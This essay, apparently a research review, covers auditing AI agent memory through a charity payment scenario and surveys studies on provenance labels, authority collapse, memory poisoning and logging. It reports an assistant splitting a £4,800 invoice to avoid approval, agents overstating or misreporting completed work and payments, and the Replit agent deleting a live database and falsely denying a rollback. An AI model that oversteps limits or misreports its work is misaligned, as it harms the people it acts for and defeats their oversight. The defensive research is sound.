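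This rollback has a serious defect for investigators because, after restoring a snapshot, the software discards the later ones to keep the history linear. If the director rolled the memory back to day 19, the day 39 snapshot containing the £5,000 line would be gone. Someone might be able to rebuild it from the underlying append-only log, but Anthropic's method of writing the old text back as a new version is safer. Rolling back memory also doesn't reverse anything outside it, so the supplier would still have the money.

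### A ledger of replaced values

In *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), the software keeps one current value for each fact and links it to the values it replaced. When new information arrives, a model labels whether it supersedes the current value, disputes it, shows that it was wrong, withdraws it, settles an earlier dispute, or only supports it. The links make changes easy to reverse. If a client's budget goes from $30,000 to $50,000 and the client later calls the increase a mistake, the software follows the link back and restores $30,000.

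Their controlled tests favour this design strongly.

- **Repeated changes.** The researchers changed an object's location up to eight times, with updates about other objects mixed in. The ledger gave the current location in all 140 cases at every length. A model that searched the raw updates fell to 25% after eight changes, although the search had nearly always found the relevant ones. It could not put them in order.
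- **Withdrawn errors.** When someone retracted a wrong update, the ledger recovered the earlier value in every case where it had recorded the update. With the retention of old values switched off, it recovered none.
- **Open disputes.** Given two conflicting reports, the ledger kept both and flagged the conflict every time. After a later check settled the matter, it answered correctly in 97.9% of cases, against 57.1% for the raw store.

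The ledger worked less well for ordinary conversation, where it was tested on questions about facts that had changed during long chat histories. When a small model wrote the entries, answers drawn from the ledger alone were right 52.6% of the time and out of date 33.3% of the time. Searching past messages did better on both measures. The ledger was most helpful when the software searched the messages and used the ledger's links to drop superseded ones, which cut outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9% but also lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 65.4%.

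Naming caused part of the trouble. With a larger model, the system filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 headings, so most facts had no history. An auditor who looked up "payment limit" might find a single value that had apparently never changed, because the value it replaced was filed under "approval threshold". Even a complete version history therefore doesn't help much unless the system files new information under the right heading.

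The latest statement also counted as the current one in the tests. Under that rule, the supplier's £5,000 would have replaced the director's £2,000. Qin and Lu leave conflicts of authority and backdated reports to future work.

### Where an item came from

A third research system concentrates on origin. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, attach three fields to every stored item x:

π(x) = ⟨o(x), t(x), ev(x)⟩.

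For each memory item x, o(x) is the kind of origin, t(x) is the creation time, which never changes, and ev(x) points to the conversation turn or file the item is based on. The five kinds of origin distinguish, for example, between dialogue, documents and things a model inferred. When a fact is corrected, the new version is added to the timeline and the old one is kept.

Zhu and Wu also define a "citation lock": the model may cite only items it opened while answering, and each claim in the answer must be supported by at least one cited item. Otherwise the system should decline to answer. They write that this structurally excludes fabrication, which seems too strong. Software can check that the model opened everything it cites, but deciding whether an item supports a claim requires a judgement about meaning, and a model can misread the right note.

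The system scored 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo, both tests of recall over long conversations. The previous best results were 94.87% and 92.50%, but other developers obtained those with their own test set-ups. The scores show that a system that records provenance can answer well, but not whether the provenance improves its answers, because Zhu and Wu did not test the system without its origin fields or its citation lock. The pointers are useful to an auditor even if they don't improve the answers. In the approvals file, a pointer from the £5,000 line to the supplier's email would have made it unnecessary to search the session logs.

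### Search indexes and inferred links

Many memory systems find items through a vector index, which represents each item as a long list of numbers (3,072 in Agent Zero Memory) and returns the items whose numbers are closest to the query's. A person can still read the stored text if the system keeps it, but can't tell from the numbers why one item came back and another didn't. To repeat a search from day 39, an investigator would need the query, the index as it stood that day, the same model that produced the numbers, and the same cut-off. It is far easier to have the harness log which items each search returned, with their version numbers.

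A search index may also no longer match the stored text. After a rollback, Su and colleagues' software restores the store first, then makes a best-effort update to any separate search index. If that update fails, a reviewer may see the restored text while the agent's searches still return the text that the rollback replaced.

Links that a model infers are guesses, but they look like facts about the history. Zhu and Wu criticise Supermemory, a commercial product in which a model decides whether a new memory updates or extends an old one. They point out that these links have no confidence score or audit trail, so a wrong link can corrupt the chain of versions without anyone noticing. Their own system also relies on a model to connect people, projects and events, so it deserves the same scrutiny.

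Inferred links can be reliable. When Qin and Lu checked all 18,306 writes in their largest test, they found that only two of 29 wrong answers to simple questions came from faulty writes. The facts in that test followed fixed templates, however, and the results from ordinary conversation were much worse. A store that uses inferred links should mark them as inferred and record which model made each one and from what text.

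### A stored item may have had no effect

Even a perfect store on day 39 shows only that the £5,000 line was available. The assistant's session may never have opened the file. If the log shows that it did, the line entered the context window, but the model may still have made little use of it. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, a model answered 27.0% of the questions correctly when it received the whole chat history, about 106,000 tokens, and 52.6% when it received about 3,000 tokens of selected messages. The full history always fitted in the window, so the model often got a question wrong even though it had received the answer.

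The charity could test whether the £5,000 line influenced the assistant by rerunning day 39 in a sandbox, with the approvals file as it was and again with the £2,000 line restored. It would need many runs of each version because a model's output varies between runs. If the assistant split the invoice in most runs with the £5,000 line and in few without it, the line probably influenced the decision. The result would show how the assistant tends to behave under those conditions, but it wouldn't establish why it made those two payments.

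## Does a stored memory keep track of who said it and what it permits?

A version history would show the charity's director that one line in the approvals file replaced another on day 20. But the new line, "Invoices up to £5,000 go straight through", reads the same whether she or a supplier said it. On day 39 the model has only that line to rely on, unless the stored item also records its source and the limits on its use.

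Consolidation, which turns conversation history into short, lasting memories, keeps a claim but drops the information about what its source entitled the agent to do with it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss authority collapse. It can happen even when the claim is true and nobody intends harm.

### When a claim becomes a permission

Zhan and colleagues use three labels for what a claim permits. The examples here are from the charity.

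| Label | What the agent may do with the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Act on it as the user's own fact, preference, decision or instruction | The director's £2,000 rule |
| Attested | Cite it as a trusted source's statement, but not as evidence of what the user wants | A calendar entry showing that the director is free on Friday |
| Unendorsed | Keep it as background, and ask the user before any protected action that depends on it | The supplier's £5,000 claim |

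Let H be the history that the agent saw, p a claim in it, and ℓ\*(p, H) the claim's correct label. Π(ℓ) is the set of uses that a label ℓ permits. If m is the memory written from p, then Π̂(m) is the set of uses that m appears to permit as it stands in the store. A false authority upgrade occurs when

Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ\*(p, H)).

An authority upgrade occurs when the stored text appears to permit at least one thing that the source did not. Authority collapse occurs when the agent, while writing the memory, erases the source details that would have prevented the upgrade. If the agent stores nothing about p, that is an omission, not a collapse.

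On day 20, p is the supplier's statement that invoices up to £5,000 go straight through. It arrived by email, so it should be labelled unendorsed. The assistant may quote the email or ask the director about it. But the line the assistant stored also appears to permit paying £4,800 without asking, which is outside the permitted set. The assistant could have avoided the upgrade by writing "A supplier's email claims that invoices up to £5,000 go straight through. The director has not confirmed this."

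### Seven memory writers and seven models

Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench, a test containing 350 matched pairs of conversations. They started from 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and telecoms, and added a claim to each in seven different ways. The user states the claim in one conversation of each pair, while in the other it comes only from a tool result or the assistant and the user never adopts it.

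For example, a user may say that their home city is Asterhaven, or the claim may appear in a third-party report inside a tool result. A careless memory writer stores "The user's home city is Asterhaven" in both cases. When a later request needs the city but doesn't name it, the agent has to take it from memory. It must make the tool call with that city if the user stated it, but must not make the same call if the claim came from the report.

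The researchers tested seven memory writers, which are sets of instructions about what to remember, with each of seven models. Five of the writers adapt instructions from existing memory products (Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta), and the researchers wrote the other two. False upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and on average writers upgraded 17.8% of the claims that the user had not authorised.

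That average overstates how well the writers preserved the source's limits, because they omitted 74.0% of the claims. They kept only 8.2% with the limits intact, and about two-thirds of the claims they kept at all had become permissions. The only combination with no upgrades stored none of its 350 unauthorised claims. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average upgrade rate of any model, 5.2%, but it kept only 11.2% of these claims. Omitting claims is also a poor safeguard because real instructions are lost too. The writers kept only 61.5% of the claims that users had made themselves.

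One of the seven kinds of claim, a procedure from an outside source that could turn into a standing rule, closely matches day 20. Writers kept such procedures in 981 of 2,450 cases, and in 839 of those (85.5%) they stored the procedure as if the user had set it.

To separate carelessness from forgetting, the researchers marked each claim and told the writers to store it. The writers then kept 83.5% of the unauthorised claims and upgraded 55.8%. When also told to record who had made each claim and whether the user had endorsed it, they kept almost as many (82.5%) but upgraded only 9.9%.

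Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average upgrade rate in the main test, 30.4%, but the lowest with source-aware instructions, 0.6%. This fits poorly with Zhan and colleagues' conclusion that the main weakness is in the underlying models. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was still 29.7% with the same instructions, so a charity would have to test its own combination of model and instructions.

### From a bare claim to a forbidden action

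An upgraded memory does harm only if a model acts on it. To test whether models would, the researchers gave the seven models a ready-made memory and the later request, and changed only how they presented the memory.

| What the model saw | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
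| The bare claim with a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The bare claim, labelled unendorsed whatever its source | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The bare claim with its correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When given only the bare claim, models took the forbidden action about as often as the permitted one, because the text didn't distinguish the two. The general warning and the blanket label stopped both kinds of action equally. Only correct labels stopped most of the forbidden actions without also stopping the permitted ones.

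Naming the source helped surprisingly little. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found something similar with five older models that decided on access requests. On four of the five, a false statement that an employee was an administrator led to wrong approvals about as often when it named a user as its source as when it didn't. Expressing doubt worked much better. "Probably an admin" cut wrong approvals from 81% to zero on two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% on the others. But most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement. If the charity's assistant had written "the supplier reports that invoices up to £5,000 go straight through", that might not have been enough on day 39.

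Zhan and colleagues then tested a complete system. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max identified the message each memory came from, and ordinary code turned the sender's role into a label. The system took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. Task success hardly changed, at 39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them. It was low in both conditions partly because the system had failed to store many of the user's statements, which labels can't recover.

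### How far the result carries

The 0.0% figure depends on one policy for assigning labels. AuthMem-Bench labels anything the user says as authorised, anything the assistant says as attested, and anything from a tool as unendorsed. Zhan and colleagues say labels depend on each organisation's policy, and the charity would need a different one. If the director emailed a new limit from her phone, the benchmark's policy would label it unendorsed because it arrived through the inbox tool. If a volunteer typed a new limit into the chat, the policy would label it authorised because the volunteer would count as the user. The charity's labels should therefore depend on who made the statement and what that person may decide.

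*Utility Under Attack* (2026) assigns trust labels by the channel through which a memory arrived, and notes that an untrusted memory may be accurate and a trusted one wrong. These labels are practical because software can assign them without knowing who is right.

The model GPT-5.6 Luna decided whether each stored memory counted as an upgrade. A second model judged 8,686 of the cases, chosen to include many hard ones, and agreed with the first on 84.6%. A third model judged the disagreements. Taking the majority view would have raised the average upgrade rate only from 17.80% to 18.03%. This small change is reassuring, but all three judges were models, and two were also among the seven being tested. The figures for actions don't depend on these judgements, because code checked each tool call against an exact answer.

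Each claim was inserted into a short scripted exchange, and 20 of the 50 starting conversations were synthetic. The test used adapted instructions from the memory products rather than the products themselves. The store returned every memory each time, so the test doesn't cover searches that miss the right one.

According to the paper's appendices, the researchers ran each case once, and four outcomes in the complete system differed between calls with identical prompts. Because the 350 cases come from only 50 conversations, the 95% interval around the 0.0% result extends to 7.1%. The full set also includes cases used to choose the system's components. On the 70 pairs set aside from that choice, forbidden actions fell from 10 to none, and the system completed 20 permitted actions in both conditions. Correct labels probably prevent most of these errors, but the evidence doesn't justify expecting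 them to prevent every one.

### Typed memory

Some developers build the separation between sources and claims into the store itself. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe MEMIR, which gives each stored item a type. The main types are

- evidence, which is the original wording of part of a conversation
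- cues, such as names, dates and topics, which help the software find things
- claims, which are statements that a model has written from the evidence

Only a claim can count as a fact, and every claim x needs support. If S is the set of stored passages and sup(x) the passages that support x, then

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S.

Each claim must therefore be supported by at least one original passage. When a search finds a passage or a cue, the software follows its links to claims and discards anything that leads to no claim. The answering model receives the selected claims with their evidence and dates, and an instruction to say when the evidence is insufficient. In one of the researchers' examples, a search returned both an earlier plan for 3 pm and a later change to 4 pm. The system used the change as direct evidence and kept the earlier plan only for contrast.

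On BEAM-100K, a test with conversation histories of about 100,000 tokens, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the best of five other systems. It scored 32.3 on resolving contradictions, compared with a previous best of 20.6. On LoCoMo, it led on most kinds of question, but on those that combine several facts it scored 70.2 with GPT-4.1-mini, below the best rival's 74.8. The researchers acknowledge that combining facts still depends heavily on the answering model and that writing typed items takes extra computation.

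These tests cover answering questions but not permission to act. The charity's £5,000 line could pass MEMIR's support rule because a real email supports it, so the charity would still need a separate label for what the claim permits.

Typed permission fields don't solve the problem on their own either. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested agents in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, without an attacker, in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*. In one case, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee, then narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing record with no authority over permissions later lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The memory writer adds refreshments to the permission, and the agent orders them.

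Agents took 0.8% of the unauthorised actions when memory writers saw the whole history at once and stored typed records, but 27.7% when the writers updated typed records from only the previous memory and the newest messages. With free-text memory updated the same way, agents took 14.9%. Once false permission was in the typed records, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Replacing the memory with a correct one reduced this to one of 390 trials.

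The agent's own logs also led to false permissions. When the researchers fed short records of past decisions back into memory, writers created 171 permissions that cited only those records, compared with four when the added lines had no content. The charity's assistant might read its record of the two £2,400 payments as a precedent. It should be able to consult that record, but should never treat it as permission to make another payment.

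Cerruti and colleagues also tried a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the power to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that power. Some errors survived because a record can cite the right person but misstate what that person allowed. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates worked better, with 4.3% unauthorised and 96.0% legitimate actions, but the memory writer needed up to three times as many input tokens. Later updates can reintroduce errors, so the charity would do best to rebuild its approvals file shortly before a large payment.

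### Keeping outside text from becoming a rule

People can also exploit authority collapse deliberately, by planting hostile text that an agent stores and later trusts. The same defences apply whether the supplier on day 20 was dishonest or mistaken.

A read-only store would stop the assistant from overwriting the director's rules. The assistant could still put the supplier's £5,000 in its own notes, so those notes need labels.

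**Labels that software enforces.** *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label persists across sessions. The harness can then either just show the label to the model or also block actions the label doesn't permit. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two approaches on six models in a simulated back office, with 150 planted items per model.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
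|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The figures are the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. Showing labels was nearly enough for four of the models. But an organisation may switch models, as the charity's software supplier might, so enforcement is safer. Motwani's planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defences, so real attacks could succeed more often.

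Labels need careful handling when software merges memories. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can get lost when a model paraphrases and combines its inputs, and that distrusting everything derived from outside material could block much useful work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label explosion, in which every item ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. Motwani saw a similar problem in practice when software merged a user's answer with an untrusted note. The result took the less trusted label, and careful models asked the user again. More than half of Gemini's exchanges with the simulated user were about details the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate eliminated the repeated questions.

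**Review before promotion to a rule.** An outside claim should become an instruction only when someone with the right authority approves it. In *PerMIT* (2026), the software shows the user the untrusted text and, if the user confirms it, copies exactly what it displayed into a new trusted item. The untrusted original stays in place. For the charity, the harness would show the director the supplier's sentence and the email it came from. If she approved it, the harness would save a new rule under her name with that day's date, and an auditor could see both the claim and her decision.

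Enforcement takes some of the user's time. With no attacker present, every model in Motwani's tests completed 86% of requests without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without enforcement. Most of the other requests involved the first use of a fact from outside, such as a supplier's new bank details. Once the user supplied or confirmed a fact, the software stored it as the user's own statement and didn't ask again.

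Review also depends on the reviewer's attention. In Motwani's test, Llama always proposed the planted items, and 15.3% of them succeeded when the simulated user approved half of the bad requests it saw. For large payments, the harness should therefore check the claim against a second source. In Kwon's tests of three models, wrong approvals fell to zero when the agent could also consult a reliable staff directory. The charity's equivalent of that directory is the director's read-only rules file.

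If a document turns out to be false or hostile, someone has to find everything the agent wrote because of it. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that carried a planted item. Without source labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved items remained, because the agent's notes did not record where they had come from. With labels, none remained. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories were removed too. Some probably would be, because the software assigned sources by session, so a genuine fact noted in the same session as a hostile document would have the same recorded source.

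## Why keep the record of work separate from the agent's persona?

Source labels show where a stored fact came from. Many agents also load a file about themselves, and facts about past work can collect there too. Such a file may end up holding three kinds of information:

- the persona, which is the name, voice, character and self-description with which the agent presents itself
- the accountable identity, which is the model version, the configuration, the credentials the agent used and the person it acted for
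- the artifact trail, which is the dated files, changes, messages and decisions that the work leaves behind, readable without asking the agent

### What goes wrong when one file holds everything

Suppose the charity names its assistant Penny, and the harness loads a single file about Penny at the start of every session. On day 38 the file reads:

> I'm Penny, your friendly and careful finance assistant! I run on the latest model and I work for the director. I always follow the approval rules. Invoices up to £5,000 go straight through. I've paid 31 invoices so far without a problem!

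An investigator can learn very little from this file. "The latest model" doesn't identify which model was used, because the phrase would stay true if the charity's software supplier switched models. The file also omits whose credentials the payment tool used and which 31 invoices Penny paid. "I always follow the approval rules" is part of Penny's character, but a reader could mistake it for the result of a check. The £5,000 line again looks like a rule with no source.

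On day 40 a volunteer finds Penny too chirpy and asks for a plainer tone. The assistant rewrites the file, and the new version leaves out the £5,000 line. Nobody meant to destroy evidence, but the director can no longer see what the assistant was working from on day 39.

Kept apart, the three would have different authors and lifetimes.

| | Persona | Accountable identity | Artifact trail |
|---|---|---|---|
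| Example | Penny's name and tone | Model and harness versions, payment key, "acting for the director" | Invoices, payments, emails, decision notes |
| Who writes it | The director | The harness | The harness, the tools and the people involved |
| How it changes | New version, old one kept | New dated entry | Additions only |
| If the charity retires Penny | Stop loading it | Revoke the credentials, keep the entries | Keep it |

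The accountable identity should also include the persona file's hash, because the persona's text can affect what the agent does.

### An agent's account of its past can be wrong

If the director asks Penny on day 42 what happened to the £4,800 invoice, the model generates a new answer from whatever text is in its context window. That answer can be wrong even when the context window contains the evidence.

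Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Some of those claims may have been true, since the figure includes statements that went further than the evidence. In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then withdrew or corrected, 69.3% overstated success. One agent said its repair "ensures tables exist" in a database, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The user found out by restarting the server. Sorting out such a problem took 4.3 further user turns on average.

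In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted in the context window, then used the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. Even under a lenient test, in which one distinctive line was enough for a file to count, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

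The models misled in different ways. When its review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 never left the gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed the review was complete 59.0% of the time. Grok-4.6 made that false claim only 9.8% of the time, but said nothing about the gap in 65.9% of cases. A charity that switched from Claude Opus 5 to Grok-4.6 might therefore see fewer false claims but more gaps left unmentioned.

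Agents can misreport payments as well as coding and review tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button and reported a "Payment has been completed" message that never appeared in the tool's output. The agent then created real calendar events from booking details it had not seen. Among the failure reports from users classified in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 (10.3%) concerned agents that misstated what they had done.

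Asking a second model to read the agent's report is a weak check. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), model judges tend to treat confident language as proof of completion. The rate of false success was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44% to 52% where none could, although the tasks also differed. Automated checks do better when they can compare the report with a record of the work. A detector that Yang and colleagues built to do this scored 93.06% on a measure that combines missed problems with false alarms. It could not make that comparison if the agent's report were the only record.

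### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025).

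The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, according to his posts reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He then wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

So the agent's statement about recovery was false, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted production data, as it said. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad also said the company had backups. The agent said it had "panicked", but the public record, which comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, contains nothing that could test this claim.

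The agent's confession probably made its false claim that the deletion couldn't be reversed more believable, because an agent that has just admitted to destroying months of work sounds as though it's holding nothing back. Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that there was "no way to reverse the operation" and cited the AI's own logs. The list of available backups would have been better evidence, and reading it didn't require the agent.

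Rolling back can also remove evidence. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers database changes "and AI conversation context". Anyone who restores the data this way should first copy the conversation elsewhere. Replit's announced fixes included separating development databases from production ones, which makes a repeat less likely but doesn't preserve the conversation.

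### A persona can change while the work must stay readable

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, and an article attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. His account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes a statement by the agent's anonymous operator, who had switched between several models from several companies, so the name MJ Rathbun covered several accountable identities.

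The persona file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down." The operator didn't know when that line was added. OpenClaw's default persona invites the agent to edit its own file, so either the operator or the agent could have written the line. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that no agent was involved.

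He could be much surer of the sequence of events, because public activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, showed that the code submission, the attack and a later apology all happened within 59 hours. He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that the record would survive after the agent stopped. A dated history of the persona file might have shown who added the line, although an anonymous operator could have invented that history too.

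Small edits to a persona can change behaviour a great deal. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen OpenClaw agents that ran for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words when only the persona file changed, and from 92 to 216 when only the model changed. The personas were deliberately extreme, each setting had a single agent, and the study measured style rather than actions such as payments. The results still justify treating the persona file as part of the configuration and keeping every version of it.

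### A familiar voice can invite too much trust

The evidence for this is weaker. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Some people got neutral answers, while others got the same answers rewritten with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web. The second group agreed with the wrong answers more often. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on how they already felt about chatbots.

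In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people adjusted an agent's personality themselves, and their trust in automation rose. The researchers attribute the rise partly to the agent's human-like manner and partly to how well it worked, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

The best counter-evidence is Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues' *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). In an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, they gave a chatbot a human name, a warmer manner and a more variable response speed. People rated it as more humanlike but no more competent. Trust rose only in some groups, and a design that raised it in one country could lower it in another.

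Neither experiment followed people who had worked with one persona for weeks, as the charity's director has. It is reasonable to assume that Penny's voice might sway her, and to give her a way to check payments without talking to Penny.

Researchers disagree about whether warmth also makes a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer and found that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) reply that further training in a neutral tone also makes models less reliable, and they blame the mismatch between the training data and the tests. A persona file doesn't retrain the model, so the charity needn't give up a friendly assistant on these grounds.

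### The case for one continuous character

Some people want an assistant that stays recognisably the same over months, and some builders think memory keeps it the same. Strix takes this view in *Memory Architecture for a Synthetic Being*, a post written in the voice of an assistant built on Claude. The assistant's personality and rules load in every conversation, along with short indexes that point to longer files. The post concludes, "Memory is structure. And structure is identity." On this view, removing the assistant's accumulated notes would change its character, so the notes and the character can't be cleanly separated. *Autoreflection* (2026) similarly treats OpenClaw's identity, memory and personality files as parts of one loop.

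Other builders keep the two separate anyway. *SemaClaw* (2026) stores persona and memory separately, on the grounds that mixing them makes behaviour shift unpredictably as memory grows. The forum proposal *Long-Horizon AI Work* avoids personas altogether. Like Strix's post, the proposal illustrates a design without showing that it works better.

The objection seems right about causes, since a persona affects what an agent does, its actions go into memory, and memory affects how it behaves next. But an audit needs only separate files with separate histories, and a trail that the agent can read but not rewrite. Strix's design already has much of this. The software commits each file change to Git and never overwrites a memory block. When the assistant reports work, it can link to the commit, which the post calls "Proof, not claims." The charity could likewise let Penny remember the volunteers'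 birthdays while keeping the payment records where Penny can't rewrite them.

### OpenClaw's separate files

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes one way to divide an agent's files. SOUL.md holds the persona and tone, IDENTITY.md the name and emoji, and AGENTS.md the operating rules. Memory goes into one dated file per day and an optional long-term file. Settings, credentials and transcripts stay outside the workspace folder.

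IDENTITY.md contains almost nothing an auditor would count as the agent's identity. The model settings and credentials are in a separate location, which OpenClaw tells users to keep out of the workspace's Git repository. An auditor needs records from both that location and the workspace.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises people to keep the persona short and versioned, and not to turn it into "a life story" or "a changelog". The default file in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* partly conflicts with that advice. It tells the agent "These files _are_ your memory", invites it to update the persona, and asks it to tell the user about any change. An agent may forget to tell the user, and Autoreflection warns that hostile text could lead an agent with write access to edit the file.

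*Is this machine playing?* (2026) adapted the template and ended it with an instruction not to modify the file. Wilson and colleagues went further and gave their agents no write permission. The charity should do the same, as with the director's read-only rules. The director herself would then make any change to Penny and commit it with a short reason. OpenClaw recommends a private Git repository and creates one for new workspaces where Git is available, but Git keeps only what someone commits, so two edits between commits would appear in the history as one.

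### Decision notes

A payment record shows what happened but not what else the assistant could have done. A decision note adds the date, the options, the reason and the approver. For day 39, it might read:

> Decision 31, day 39, 10:20. Invoice for £4,800.
> Options: ask the director, pay in full (the payment tool rejected this), or pay in two parts.
> Chosen: two payments of £2,400.
> Reason given by the assistant: the approvals file allows invoices up to £5,000 to be paid without approval.
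> Approver: none.

The director could search for notes with no approver and find this one the same day. The assistant can draft the options and the reason, but the harness should fill in the approver from an actual approval. Otherwise a model that overstates its work could also claim more permission than it was given. The note uses the label "reason given" because a written reason may not be the real cause.

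*Your AI assistant's memory should belong to you* (2026) describes one practitioner's version of this, which has no approver field. The writer found 35 notes that a coding assistant had saved in six folders on one computer. The writer now keeps one maintained record of each project decision in Git and treats the assistant's own notes as raw material to review. If they conflict, the maintained record takes precedence. To test this setup, the writer suggests opening a fresh session, asking the assistant to find a decision and explain its conditions without being given the answer, and comparing its response with the record.

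### Linking sessions to changes

Programmers already have tools that connect an agent's conversation to the change it produced. One of them, Entire, saves a checkpoint of the prompts, transcript, tool calls and changed files whenever someone commits code, and puts the checkpoint's ID in the commit message. A reviewer can go from a line of code to the conversation behind it without asking the agent.

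The link between a session and its commit can be missing or wrong. Entire's documentation lists cases in which the software doesn't capture a session, such as when its hooks (the small programs that trigger the capture) weren't installed or didn't run. Someone can attach the session later, but Entire then links it to the latest commit, which may not be the one the session produced. Late attachments should therefore be labeled as late.

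Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for such links, so that different tools can read them. To find out where line 50 of a file came from, a reviewer would

1. use Git to find the commit that last changed the line
2. look up the trace record for that commit and file
3. find the range of lines that includes line 50, and follow its link to the conversation

Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes that Git history can't show whether a person or an AI made a change. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the format's supporters. But version 0.1.0 was a request for comments, and a valid record can contain only the fact that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50, with no model version or link to a conversation. The format has no standard field for an approver or for the person the agent acted for, although a company could add its own. It also doesn't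 specify how to store data, so a link stops working if the company holding the conversation deletes it.

Entire keeps its transcripts in the code repository, on a separate branch. Git AI moved its transcripts out of the repository in version 1.0.0 to keep personal data and secrets from leaking into Git, and leaves only authorship notes and pointers there. Git AI's approach seems better for a charity whose conversations include bank details.

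The charity's payments aren't commits, so these tools wouldn't cover them. The harness could do the same job by putting the decision number in each payment's reference. When the director found two £2,400 payments on the bank statement, both marked "decision 31", she could go straight to the note and from there to the session.

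## What must a log entry hold about what was asked, known and changed?

The decision note for day 39 gives the assistant's reason for splitting the invoice and shows that nobody approved it. It doesn't show which version of the approvals file the assistant had opened, which model was running, or how much the charity owed before and after the payment. The harness has to record those facts at the time, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

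### Five questions for an auditor

Nian and colleagues work out what a log needs by starting from the finding that an auditor has to deliver. They write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the verdict (the agent complied with a stated rule or violated it), r is whoever was responsible, and σ is the record's protection against alteration. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so auditability has five dimensions.

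| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
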